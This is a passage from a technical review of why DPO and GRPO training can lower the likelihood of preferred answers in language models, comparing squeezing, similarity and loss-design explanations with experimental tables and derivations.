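In the last case, class 42 had almost no probability to lose, so nearly all of class 11's gain came from classes that the update did not target. The pattern was even clearer with 1,000 classes, and a language model's vocabulary is usually many times larger. The shift also depends on the effective step size, which is the learning rate multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector, so long feature vectors can produce a large shift even at a low learning rate.

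Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, repeated these experiments with 50 and 1,000 classes, in a model with no language, no sequences and no deep network. They report that penalizing an unlikely class again moved probability toward the most likely one, but that the largest change was only about three in a million. When a distribution is already highly concentrated, one penalty has little probability to move. The reproduction therefore confirms the direction of the effect, but serious harm to a model would take many such penalties or a less concentrated starting point.

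### Why stored preference pairs trigger it

DPO often trains on stored pairs of answers that the model didn't write, so its penalties tend to fall on unlikely answers, where squeezing is worst. The likeliest answer may also have little in common with the preferred one, in which case the probability it gains doesn't help the preferred answer. When the model writes the rejected answer itself, the penalty is more likely to fall on or near a high-probability answer, and the probability moves to other answers that were already fairly likely. Ren and Sutherland offer this as one reason on-policy versions of DPO tend to perform better.

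The problem can grow during training because DPO makes the rejected answers less likely, so later penalties fall on answers with lower probabilities. Ren adds that the penalties accumulate across prompts. In a dataset of 5,000 pairs, each preferred answer receives one direct upward push per epoch, while the model receives 4,999 penalties from other prompts. Each penalty may lower the preferred answer's probability only slightly, but if most of them do so, their total can outweigh the single upward push.

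As the previous section described, the terms that cause squeezing cancel when a pair consists of two single tokens after the same prompt. Ren acknowledges this objection but replies that the cancellation is complete only while the two answers share the same preceding text. Once one answer begins "I think" and the other "I don't", the model predicts their next tokens from different contexts, and the two updates no longer offset each other exactly.

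Ren tested this reply on a miniature model, trained on random sequences, that predicts each token from the one before it and has a vocabulary of 16 tokens. Positive updates alone made the model's distributions flatter, because they raised the probability of many different tokens. Equal numbers of positive and negative updates made the distributions more concentrated. Ren concludes that positive updates spread probability across tokens, while negative updates repeatedly move it to the same few.

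Chance may account for part of that result. Equal upward and downward pushes on random tokens would gradually spread the logits apart even without squeezing, and widely spread logits produce a concentrated distribution. The experiment still shows that pairing each penalty with a reward is not enough to prevent concentration.

### Where the probability went

Ren and Sutherland next ran DPO on the same models and datasets and measured the same kinds of answers. The gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers kept widening, as intended. But the preferred answer's log-probability fell, after rising at first in some runs, while the rejected answer's fell faster.

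The rephrasings also became less likely, and their relative rates of decline fit the kernel. Rephrasings of the preferred answer lost probability faster than the preferred answer itself, which training still pushed up directly. They lost it more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected answer, because some of that upward push spilled over to them.

In one set of runs, Ren and Sutherland ran ten epochs of supervised finetuning, then switched to DPO at the same learning rate. Confidence in almost every tracked answer then dropped much faster than before. Even scrambled words, which resemble neither answer in a pair, lost probability quickly. Spillover from the rejected answer cannot easily explain why such unrelated text became less likely. Ren treats the drop as a sign of a general downward pressure that doesn't depend on similarity.

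The models also lost confidence faster under DPO after ten epochs of supervised finetuning than after one. The squeezing account predicts this because longer finetuning concentrates the distribution and leaves the rejected answers less likely when DPO begins.

If all these answers were becoming less likely, others had to become more likely. To find them, Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred answer, given the correct text up to that point, and added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. Over eight epochs of DPO, the total rose from −113 to −63. By comparison, supervised finetuning, which directly trains the model to produce the preferred answer, raised that answer's log-probability from about −130 to −90.

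For a 100-token answer, a rise from −113 to −63 would mean that the typical top token's probability went from about 0.32 to 0.53. Ren found a similar increase when he replaced the preceding text with random words, so the models had become more certain of their top choice even in contexts unrelated to a good answer.

As Ren points out, each of these top tokens follows the text of the preferred answer, whereas in ordinary use the model continues from its own earlier choices. The top tokens therefore don't form a response that the model would write. The researchers also picked the top token again at every measurement, so it could change during training. The result is good evidence that the model's next-token distributions narrowed, but it doesn't show that one particular response gained the missing probability.

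Ren and Sutherland also link squeezing to a common fault in which a model keeps repeating the same phrase. A narrower distribution makes it easier for the model to get stuck on a few likely tokens. Some of their models did repeat phrases after DPO, including one that kept thanking the user. They consider squeezing a reasonable explanation but did not isolate it as the cause.

### Training on the rejected answers first

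If penalties harm the rest of the distribution most when the rejected answers are unlikely, making those answers more likely beforehand should help. Ren and Sutherland therefore used both the rejected and the preferred answers in supervised finetuning, then ran DPO as usual. Many rejected answers are reasonable replies that someone merely liked less, and DPO pushes their probability down hard until the model separates them from the preferred ones. This makes it less counterintuitive to first train the model on answers it will later have to avoid.

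The measurements changed as predicted. When DPO began, the total for the top tokens dropped sharply instead of rising, because the rejected answers were now among the model's most likely, so the penalties lowered them directly. Other answers lost confidence more slowly than under the standard procedure.

To see whether the responses improved, they trained a Qwen1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters on Anthropic-HH in both ways and collected answers to 1,000 test questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku judged which answer was more helpful. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the model that had first trained on both kinds of answer:

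| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO the model was slightly worse, as expected after training on the rejected answers. After four epochs both judges clearly preferred it, though they disagreed about the size of the gain. With about 1,000 comparisons, Claude's 51.5% preference for it after two epochs is too close to 50% to count as a difference. The gain may also come from having more training data, because the remedy doubles the number of answers in the supervised stage, and Ren and Sutherland did not test whether other additional answers would have helped as much.

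Mouiche and Bahi tried the remedy on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, again with 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. They measured changes in natural-log units, where a fall of one unit makes an answer about 2.7 times less likely. The answers people preferred fell by 11.9 units under standard DPO and by 12.2 with the remedy. Unrelated answers fell by 27.6 units under standard DPO and by 20.3 with the remedy. In this test, the remedy reduced the damage to the rest of the distribution but did not protect the preferred answers.

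A version of DPO that weakens the penalty once the rejected answer becomes unlikely did protect the preferred answers, which rose by a little over one unit. This supports the claim that late penalties on unlikely answers cause much of the harm. It can't show that they do so only by squeezing, because a weaker penalty would also reduce any harm that comes from similarity between the preferred and rejected answers.

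Ren warns that the remedy carries a safety risk. If a rejected answer contains dangerous or offensive material, supervised finetuning on that answer teaches the model to produce such material, and DPO may not fully reverse this. He suggests training on a variety of acceptable alternatives instead, or removing the sensitive parts first.

### Larger models and other kinds of training

Ren and Sutherland's largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, so their experiments leave open whether squeezing matters at greater scale. Mouiche and Bahi ran standard DPO on two models with about 7 billion parameters and got very different results on Anthropic-HH:

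| Model | Change in preferred answers | Change in rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −11.90 | −26.35 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −6.24 | −10.45 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.06 | −0.88 |

The Qwen result shows that preferred answers can also lose a good deal of probability in a model of this size. Mouiche and Bahi conclude from the LLaMA result that size alone does not determine how much squeezing occurs. But the probability of LLaMA's rejected answers hardly changed either, which suggests that training had changed the model very little, so the absence of harm is weak evidence that the model resists squeezing.

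Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, applied the decomposition to a 72-billion-parameter model that handles both images and text. Their training method includes weaker penalties on unlikely answers. It scored 142.6 on a standard measure of image captions, against 136.9 for ordinary DPO. The gain fits the squeezing account, but the method also changed the supervised stage, and a caption score doesn't measure where the probability went.

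Ren and Sutherland's analysis is also limited by its reliance on teacher forcing, which trains the model on fixed text. They therefore do not apply it directly to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers as it learns. They do cite a machine-translation study by Choshen and colleagues as indirect support. That study compared rewards between 0 and 1 with the same rewards shifted to between −0.5 and 0.5. The shift introduced negative updates, and the model's distribution became more concentrated. In plain REINFORCE, such a shift does not change the average update, so the added concentration would have to come from the individual samples or other details of the training.

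Unlike the experiments, the proof covers only one negative update on a single choice, in a model with fixed features. In a language model, each update also changes the features, so a penalty on one answer can lower the probability of another with similar features, however probable either one is. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that Razin and colleagues take this similarity into account. They say that the two analyses mostly agree, that they differ mainly on the squeezing effect, and that explaining how they fit together will take more detailed work.

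## The view that the harm comes from similarity between good and bad answers

Razin and colleagues blame similarity between the two answers in a pair, rather than squeezing, for the way DPO makes good answers less likely. In what they call likelihood displacement, the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls during training even as the preference loss falls. Displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, as when "Yes" loses probability to "yes", and catastrophic if they are substantially worse, as when "No" loses probability to "Yes".

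### One prompt and one word

Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, long answers, or the supervised finetuning that comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues designed an experiment with only one training example and one-token answers. They showed a model a statement and asked whether the model would say it. After a short round of supervised finetuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO on this prompt, with one token preferred and another rejected. They did this ten times for each pair of tokens, with different prompts, and discarded any run in which the loss rose.

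| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred word | Gaining words with a similar meaning | Gaining words with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other forms of "yes" | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space | "Yes" in several forms |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other forms of "yes" | none |
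| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other forms of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of "yes" | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other forms of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two words were opposites, the probability moved to other spellings of the preferred word. When they had similar meanings, some of it moved to words that meant something else.

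These falls are the largest between any two points in a run, so they include temporary dips. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps of training the model to prefer "No" over "Never". By step 25 the probability had moved to "no" with a space before it, and at step 100 it was still on forms of "no". In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" was 0.84 higher at the end of the same training than at the start, and "yes" or "Yeah" was among the three biggest early gainers in at most three of the ten runs. The reversal of meaning was therefore temporary in these runs, and would matter most to a developer who stopped training early.

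### Why "Yes" can gain from a comparison of "No" with "Never"

A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding, $h$. It also stores an output vector $W_j$ for each token $j$, and the token's logit is the dot product $W_j \cdot h$. Real training changes $h$ only indirectly, through the network's weights. Razin and colleagues simplify this by treating each hidden embedding as a parameter that training can move freely. For a pair of single tokens, a small DPO step then makes three changes, all scaled by the same step size:

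$$\Delta h \propto W_{+} - W_{-}, \qquad \Delta W_{+} \propto h, \qquad \Delta W_{-} \propto -h$$

The logit for "Yes" changes because $h$ moves, even though the output vector for "Yes" stays the same. The change is proportional to $W_{\text{Yes}} \cdot (W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}})$. The subtraction removes what the two vectors have in common. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so the difference may have little to do with saying no.

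Suppose a model has only three words and two-number vectors. The first number represents agreement and the second represents how plain the reply is. The hidden embedding starts at (−0.1, 0.7), and one step of size 0.05 trains the model to prefer "No" over "Never":

| Word | Output vector at the start | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−3, 3) | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Never | (−6, 0) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
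| Yes | (3, 3) | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (3, 3), which is the vector for "Yes". The step improves the DPO loss because "No" goes from 6 times as likely as "Never" to 16 times as likely, but it also makes "Yes" the model's top answer.

In general, Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token does worse the larger this quantity is:

$$W_{+} \cdot W_{-} + \sum_{j \neq y^+,\, y^-} p_j \; W_j \cdot (W_{+} - W_{-})$$

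The first term is large when the two words have similar output vectors. The sum is large when the output vectors of other likely words point in the direction of the difference. That direction also determines which of the other words gain most.

Measurements on the real models fit this explanation. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the difference between the output vectors had a length of 0.16 along the vector for "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it. In OLMo-1B, however, the lengths were 1.62 and 2.26 for "No" over "Never", and 1.53 and 2.01 for "Yes" over "No". These proportions are similar, but only training on "No" over "Never" made an opposite answer more likely. The split between the two lengths shows that a reversal is possible but does not predict when one will occur.

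### A similarity score for longer answers

In an answer with many tokens, the model computes a new hidden embedding at each position. The theory compares every position in the preferred answer with every position in the rejected one. Each comparison multiplies the dot product of the two hidden embeddings by a weight that measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at those positions. A positive result means that penalizing the rejected token also lowers the probability of the preferred token. Comparisons between positions within the preferred answer usually contribute to raising its probability.

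Razin and colleagues found that more than 69% of these weights were positive on average, so they set them all to one. This gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}(y^+, y^-) = \Big(\sum_{k} h^+_k\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_{k'} h^-_{k'}\Big) - \Big\| \sum_{k} h^+_k \Big\|^2$$

$h^+_k$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$th token of the preferred answer, and $h^-_{k'}$ is the one from which it predicts the $k'$th token of the rejected answer. A higher score means this particular model represents the two answers more similarly. Computing the score requires one pass through the data and no training.

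To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in the preference dataset UltraFeedback, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures did not predict the losses. One counted the edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and the other compared only the final hidden embeddings.

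The length of the rejected answers may explain part of the ranking. Almost all the dot products between hidden embeddings are positive, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms to the score. The highest-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected answers. The researchers therefore used a version of the score that divides by the answers' lengths in their next experiment.

### Training a model to refuse can make it comply

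Razin and colleagues tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse more dangerous requests. Both models already refused most of them. For each of several hundred unsafe prompts, they sampled two answers from each model. They ranked refusals above compliant answers and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO often trained the model to prefer one refusal over another.

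Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on prompts outside the training set. Before training, Llama gave two almost identical refusals to a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email. Safety training often reduces refusals when developers also train for helpfulness, but here the training data rewarded only refusal.

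The researchers compared three remedies. They added a supervised loss on the preferred answers, kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, or replaced the data with clear pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer that other models had written. The table gives the average change in the preferred answers' log-probability:

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
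|---|---|---|
| DPO on the model's own answers | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| The same, with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the least similar 5% of pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on clear pairs from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 |

Both the supervised term and the filter prevented the drop in refusals, but the filter raised refusal rates more, even though the preferred answers still lost a lot of probability. Much of that probability presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement harmless. A fall in the preferred answer's log-probability is therefore a poor measure of harm by itself.

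The 5% filter left only about 18 pairs, so the model also received far fewer updates, which could explain some of the benefit. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again with more data. Training on the full-sized dataset of clear pairs caused no drop in refusals, which is some evidence that fewer updates don't explain the whole benefit, although the researchers used a fifth of the learning rate for that dataset.

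Other ways of removing similar pairs may not work as well. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, dropped pairs whose two answers had close log-probabilities under a reference model. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo only from 32.6% to 32.9%, and lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's from 24.1% to 23.9%. Two answers can have equal probabilities without having similar hidden embeddings, and Chen and colleagues suggest that CHES might separate the pairs better.

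They also trained on the removed pairs with a method that makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks which ones make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. The method then adjusts the model in the directions of the changes that did both. Using only 100 of the removed pairs, it raised the win rates to 35.8% for Llama and 26.2% for Mistral. Similar pairs can evidently contain useful information that filtering discards.

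### When both log-probabilities fall

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive a condition that does not depend on treating hidden embeddings as free parameters. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities with respect to all the model's parameters. A DPO step moves the parameters by $C(g^+ - g^-)$, where $C$ is a positive number. For a small step, the change in each log-probability is approximately the dot product of its own gradient with that movement:

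$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \approx C\left(\|g^+\|^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^-) \approx C\left(g^+ \cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2\right)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives $C\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$, which is never negative. The margin therefore grows, but the two answers can move in three ways:

| Size of $g^+ \cdot g^-$ | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below both $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ and $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ | rises | falls |
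| Above $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ but below $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ | falls | falls further |
| Above $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ but below $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ | rises | rises less |

For example, suppose the preferred gradient has length 2, the rejected gradient has length 3, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, so their dot product is 4.8. The preferred answer then changes by $4 - 4.8 = -0.8$ and the rejected one by $4.8 - 9 = -4.2$, in units of $C$.

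Yuan and colleagues call this dependence gradient entanglement. It implies that the preferred answer's probability falls only if the cosine between the two answers' gradients exceeds the ratio of the preferred gradient's length to the rejected gradient's length. If the gradients are equally long, that probability cannot fall to first order, however similar the answers are. The researchers found that the rejected gradient was often longer. CHES has the same structure, since it also subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's vector from a dot product.

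The rejected answer can also become more likely. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on a dataset of human-rated summaries, the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fell in Llama-3 8B but tended to rise in Mistral 7B. Making the rejected answer more likely is a particular concern when that answer is dangerous.

Shared words help explain why the gradients overlap. Yuan and colleagues analyzed two answers that differ only in calling a message's sentiment "positive" or "negative" and then end with the same phrase. They used a simple model that predicts this ending slightly better after the preferred word. In this model, a DPO step raises the probability of the preferred word and leaves the probabilities of earlier words unchanged. But it lowers the probabilities of the words that follow, because the penalty on the rejected answer applies to the same words in a nearly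 identical context. A longer shared ending therefore produces a larger total fall.

One experiment tested this view by training the small model GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred answer became more likely when it was a single word, but less likely when other words followed, and the drop was larger when the ending was longer. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in partly opposite directions, while those for identical words in the two answers were often closely aligned.

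The condition itself predicted the results less well than this pattern did. It wrongly predicted that the preferred answers with shared endings would become more likely, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that their small-step approximation was too loose. Single-word answers can also lose probability. Razin and colleagues saw this happen to "Yes", at least temporarily, when they trained models to prefer it over "No".

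### Nearly correct answers in reinforcement learning

GRPO also contrasts good and bad answers, but it samples both from the model itself. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for displacement in GRPO in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They use the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for cases where training lowers a correct answer's log-probability or raises it only slightly.

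The researchers tested each question separately. They sampled eight answers and kept the question only if some were right and some wrong. They applied one GRPO update, measured how much the log-probability of the correct answers changed, and reset the model before the next question. They repeated the test with every negative advantage set to zero, so that training rewarded the correct answers without penalizing the wrong ones.

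Under GRPO, the correct answers to many questions became less likely in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and barely more likely in two Qwen models. Their likelihood rose much more without the negative updates, often several times as much for the questions that GRPO had helped least. But in the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the likelihood of the correct answers to some questions rose more with the negative updates.

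The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. Some of these answers contained mostly sound reasoning, and others reached the right result but gave it in the wrong format. One question was how many primes below 30 are odd. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of the odd ones, giving 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalizes the correct steps in that answer as heavily as the mistake.

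Deng and colleagues extended the theorem behind CHES to groups of answers and turned it into a score for each token. The negative token hidden reward (NTHR) of token $k'$ in a wrong answer is

$$s_{k'} = \sum_{i} \sum_{k} \alpha_{k,k'}\; h^{+}_{i,k} \cdot h^-_{k'}$$

The sums cover every token $k$ in every correct answer $i$, and $\alpha_{k,k'}$ is the similarity of the model's prediction errors at the two positions. A high score means that penalizing the token would greatly lower the probability of the correct answers. In the example about primes, high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

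The method scores each token in the correct answers by how strongly it supports the correct answers as a group. It averages these scores within each correct answer and uses the lowest average as a cutoff. It then weakens or removes the penalty on wrong-answer tokens that score above the cutoff. In the one-update test, this raised the correct answers' gains on every question. Removing the penalty from the same number of random tokens helped much less, so the benefit did not come simply from penalizing fewer tokens.

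Full training runs produced smaller differences. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

The gains are all in the same direction, but some depend on very few problems. One of the five tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, and a single extra correct answer on it accounts for most of the 0.8-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

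Deng and colleagues also trained that model on positive updates alone. Its average accuracy was 39.8%, 1.3 points below ordinary GRPO. One AIME question again accounts for about half of the difference, so this is weak evidence that negative updates improve accuracy. The result does suggest that making the sampled correct answers more likely is not enough to make a model more accurate, since positive updates alone generally raised the likelihood of those answers much more than ordinary GRPO did.

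### How search agents collapse

Displacement can have worse effects when a model uses a search engine. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion or 7 billion parameters, to answer factual questions by writing search queries and reading the results. Under ordinary GRPO, the reward of all four models fell to zero within 300 steps.

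A decline in the likelihood of the correct answers was an early sign that training would fail. In one run, this likelihood barely changed at first, then fell steadily between steps 60 and 120 while the reward was still rising. After about step 120 it dropped sharply, the gradients became extremely large, and training failed. When the one-update test was repeated at different stages, an update between steps 120 and 140 lowered the likelihood of the correct answers on more than half of the questions.

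Similarity grew during training because the model learned to search effectively before it learned to answer well. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong answers began with a query that retrieved the same documents as a correct answer's query. GRPO penalized these good queries along with the mistakes that followed. The model's confidence in its first query fell faster than its confidence in the next step, and eventually the model began to write nonsense.

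Deng and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing spiral. Displacement lowers the model's confidence in its answers, low-confidence answers produce larger gradients, and larger gradients cause more displacement. Search results also lower the model's confidence in what it writes next, because they contain text unlike its own.

Their remedy adds a penalty when an update reduces the likelihood of a query or reply within an answer that scored at or above the group average. The penalty applies only to the tokens that became less likely. A weight of 0.2 prevented the collapse, while a weight of 0.01 delayed it by only about 20 steps. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, average accuracy rose from 35.0% with GRPO to 48.0% with the penalty, even though the GRPO figure came from the best checkpoint before the collapse. For the 3-billion-parameter base model, a version of the penalty that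 is gentler on the final answer raised average accuracy from 31.2% to 44.0%.

This is good evidence that falling likelihood contributes to the collapse. It doesn't prove that similarity is the root cause, because the penalty limits drops in the likelihood of good answers, whatever causes them. Other researchers have blamed differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model on them, and the penalty might reduce that problem too.

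### Similarity compared with squeezing

Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't explain their single-word experiments. They prove that if the hidden embedding is fixed and each answer is a single token, the preferred token never loses probability under DPO, because the positive update always makes up for any squeezing. Ren replies that the two updates stop canceling once the answers diverge, but this applies to longer answers, so the single-word result is still explained by the similarity account.

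The accounts also differ about which rejected answers are dangerous. On the squeezing account, pairs sampled from the model should be safer than pairs from other sources. But in the refusal experiment, the preferred answers lost probability when both answers came from the model and gained probability when other models had written them. The lower learning rate for the outside pairs may have contributed to this difference, and unfamiliar refusals also have more room to become more likely. Still, the losses on the model's own answers, like those in GRPO, show that on-policy data does not prevent displacement.

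The squeezing account better explains where the probability goes in longer answers. Ren and Sutherland measured a large rise in the probability of the model's top next-token choices, as their account predicts. Razin and colleagues can identify which tokens gain probability when the answer is a single token, but they say it is difficult to describe which longer answers will gain.

The fall in the probability of scrambled text that Ren and Sutherland measured also favors the squeezing explanation. Similarity can explain some effects across prompts, but the proof of this covers only single-token answers. Razin and colleagues prove that training on a pair of answers to one prompt can lower the probability of the preferred answer to another, even when the two pairs do not conflict.

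Repeated squeezing should narrow a model's distribution, but the search agents' entropy rose sharply before they collapsed. Squeezing therefore can't be the main process in that failure. The distributions of Ren and Sutherland's models did narrow, however, so neither account covers every case.

The two causes can also act together. Ren and Sutherland co-wrote the GRPO study with Deng and colleagues. It attributes most of the displacement to similarity but suggests that squeezing may sometimes help by moving probability toward correct answers that are already likely. In the search study, Deng and colleagues prove that wrong answers do the most damage when they are both unlikely and similar to correct ones. Training pushes hard against an unlikely token, and similarity makes more of that push fall on the good answer.

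## The view that losses built on differences leave the overall level free

Squeezing and similarity explain how a penalty on one answer can lower the probability of another. Other researchers attribute the drop to the loss function, because DPO's loss doesn't change when the log-probabilities of both answers rise or fall by the same amount.

Suppose a reference model gives two 50-token answers a log-probability of −50 each, and DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ could produce either of these models:

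| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −50 | −50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Model A | −45 | −65 | 20 | 0.13 |
| Model B | −95 | −115 | 20 | 0.13 |

Models A and B have the same loss, and their next updates have the same weight $w$. But a typical token in the preferred answer has a probability of 0.41 in Model A and 0.15 in Model B, compared with 0.37 in the reference model. Model B has become much less likely than the reference model to write that answer.

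Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the problem as a single constraint on two unknown probabilities. They add that the two probabilities can rise only until they sum to one, but can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

Rafailov and colleagues knew that preferences determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. In their theory this is harmless, because adding a constant to the reward of every possible answer doesn't change which model is best. But a preference dataset usually covers only two answers per prompt, and both can lose probability to answers outside the dataset.

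*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) splits the DPO loss into a term that raises or lowers each answer according to how often people prefer it, and a regularizer that keeps the model near its reference. The regularizer fixes the overall level when it covers every possible answer. Standard DPO computes it only on the labeled pairs, where it depends only on differences between answers and so leaves the overall level free.

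Guo and colleagues prove that with the full regularizer, the best solution, if one exists, multiplies the reference probability of every unseen answer by the same constant $C$. It multiplies the reference probabilities of preferred answers by more than $C$ and those of rejected answers by less. These multipliers average one when weighted by the reference probabilities, so with a single pair, the preferred answer must become more likely than it was in the reference model.

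### Why the level tends to fall

A free level could also rise, and Yuan and colleagues saw both answers become more likely in one model. A fall is more common, and Guo and colleagues suggest this is because both answers are far more likely than meaningless text after supervised finetuning, so general forgetting tends to lower them. Once the margin between them is wide, the loss does almost nothing to raise them again.

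*From r to Q* (2024) argues that likelihoods should fall under DPO. For answers sampled from the reference model, the average change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The right-hand side is zero at the start and negative once the model has changed. Developers often create the reference model by finetuning on the preferred answers, so its samples resemble those answers. In an experiment with Reddit summaries, the probability of the preferred answers fell when supervised finetuning came before DPO, but stayed above its starting level when supervised finetuning was skipped.

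The identity holds for any change to a model, including an improvement. Suppose training moves two answers from probabilities of 0.5 each to 0.9 for the preferred answer and 0.1 for the other. Their log-probabilities change by +0.59 and −1.61, so the average falls by 0.51 even though the preferred answer became more likely. The argument therefore explains why the average falls, but not why the log-probability of a particular preferred answer would fall.

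An experiment in *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirms that the lost probability goes to answers outside the dataset, whose quality the training loss does not measure.

### A penalty that covers only the answers in the dataset

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that DPO's loss also follows from a badly designed goal. They start from DPO's original goal but allow other measures of distance from the reference model besides KL divergence:

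$$D_f = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(t_y), \qquad t_y = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

KL divergence corresponds to $f(t) = t \log t$. At the best solution, the difference between two answers' rewards is $\beta f'(t^+) - \beta f'(t^-)$, where $t^+$ and $t^-$ are the ratios for the preferred and rejected answers. Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives a DPO-style loss.

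Now suppose the sum covers only the answers in the dataset, so the model can change the probability of every other answer without penalty. The reward difference between the two labeled answers still has the same formula, so the DPO loss is the same whether the objective penalizes changes to the whole distribution or only to the answers in the dataset.

Under the restricted goal, Pipano and colleagues prove that each dataset answer ends with a probability of at most $c$ times its reference probability, where $f$ is lowest at $c$. The result requires $c$ to be at most 1 and some unseen answer to have a reward at least as high as those of the dataset answers. They consider the reward assumption mild because almost every possible answer is unseen.

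If a dataset answer has more than $c$ times its reference probability, the proof moves the excess to the best unseen answer. The expected reward does not fall, and the penalty shrinks because $f$ is lowest at $c$, so the original solution wasn't the best one.

For KL divergence, $f'(t) = \log t + 1$, so $c = 1/e$, or about 0.37. At that point $f$ is negative, so the penalty becomes a bonus for making the dataset answers less likely. Training can't exploit the full KL divergence this way, because the full divergence also includes a penalty for increasing probability elsewhere, which at least cancels the bonus.

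A factor of $1/e$ lowers an answer's log-probability by only one nat, far less than the falls of 12 to 59 nats in some of the experiments described earlier. But it is only the minimum fall. In the KL case, the exact change is

$$\log t_y = -1 - \frac{\hat r - r_y}{\beta}$$

where $\hat r$ is the highest reward among the unseen answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward just one point below $\hat r$ produces a fall of 11 nats.

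The result shows that the loss permits such a solution, but not that training will reach it. The theory leaves out the optimizer, the starting point and how shared parameters link the answers.

### SquaredPO

Pipano and colleagues derive two conditions for choosing $f$. First, the slope $f'(t)$ must go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, assuming it has a limit there. This ensures that the best solution gives every answer nonzero probability, which the derivation of the loss requires. Second, $f$ must reach its minimum at $t \geq 1$, so that the bound no longer forces dataset answers below their reference probabilities. They call a function that meets the second condition displacement-resistant.

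Their choice, $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, meets both conditions and has its lowest point at exactly 1. It gives the SquaredPO loss:

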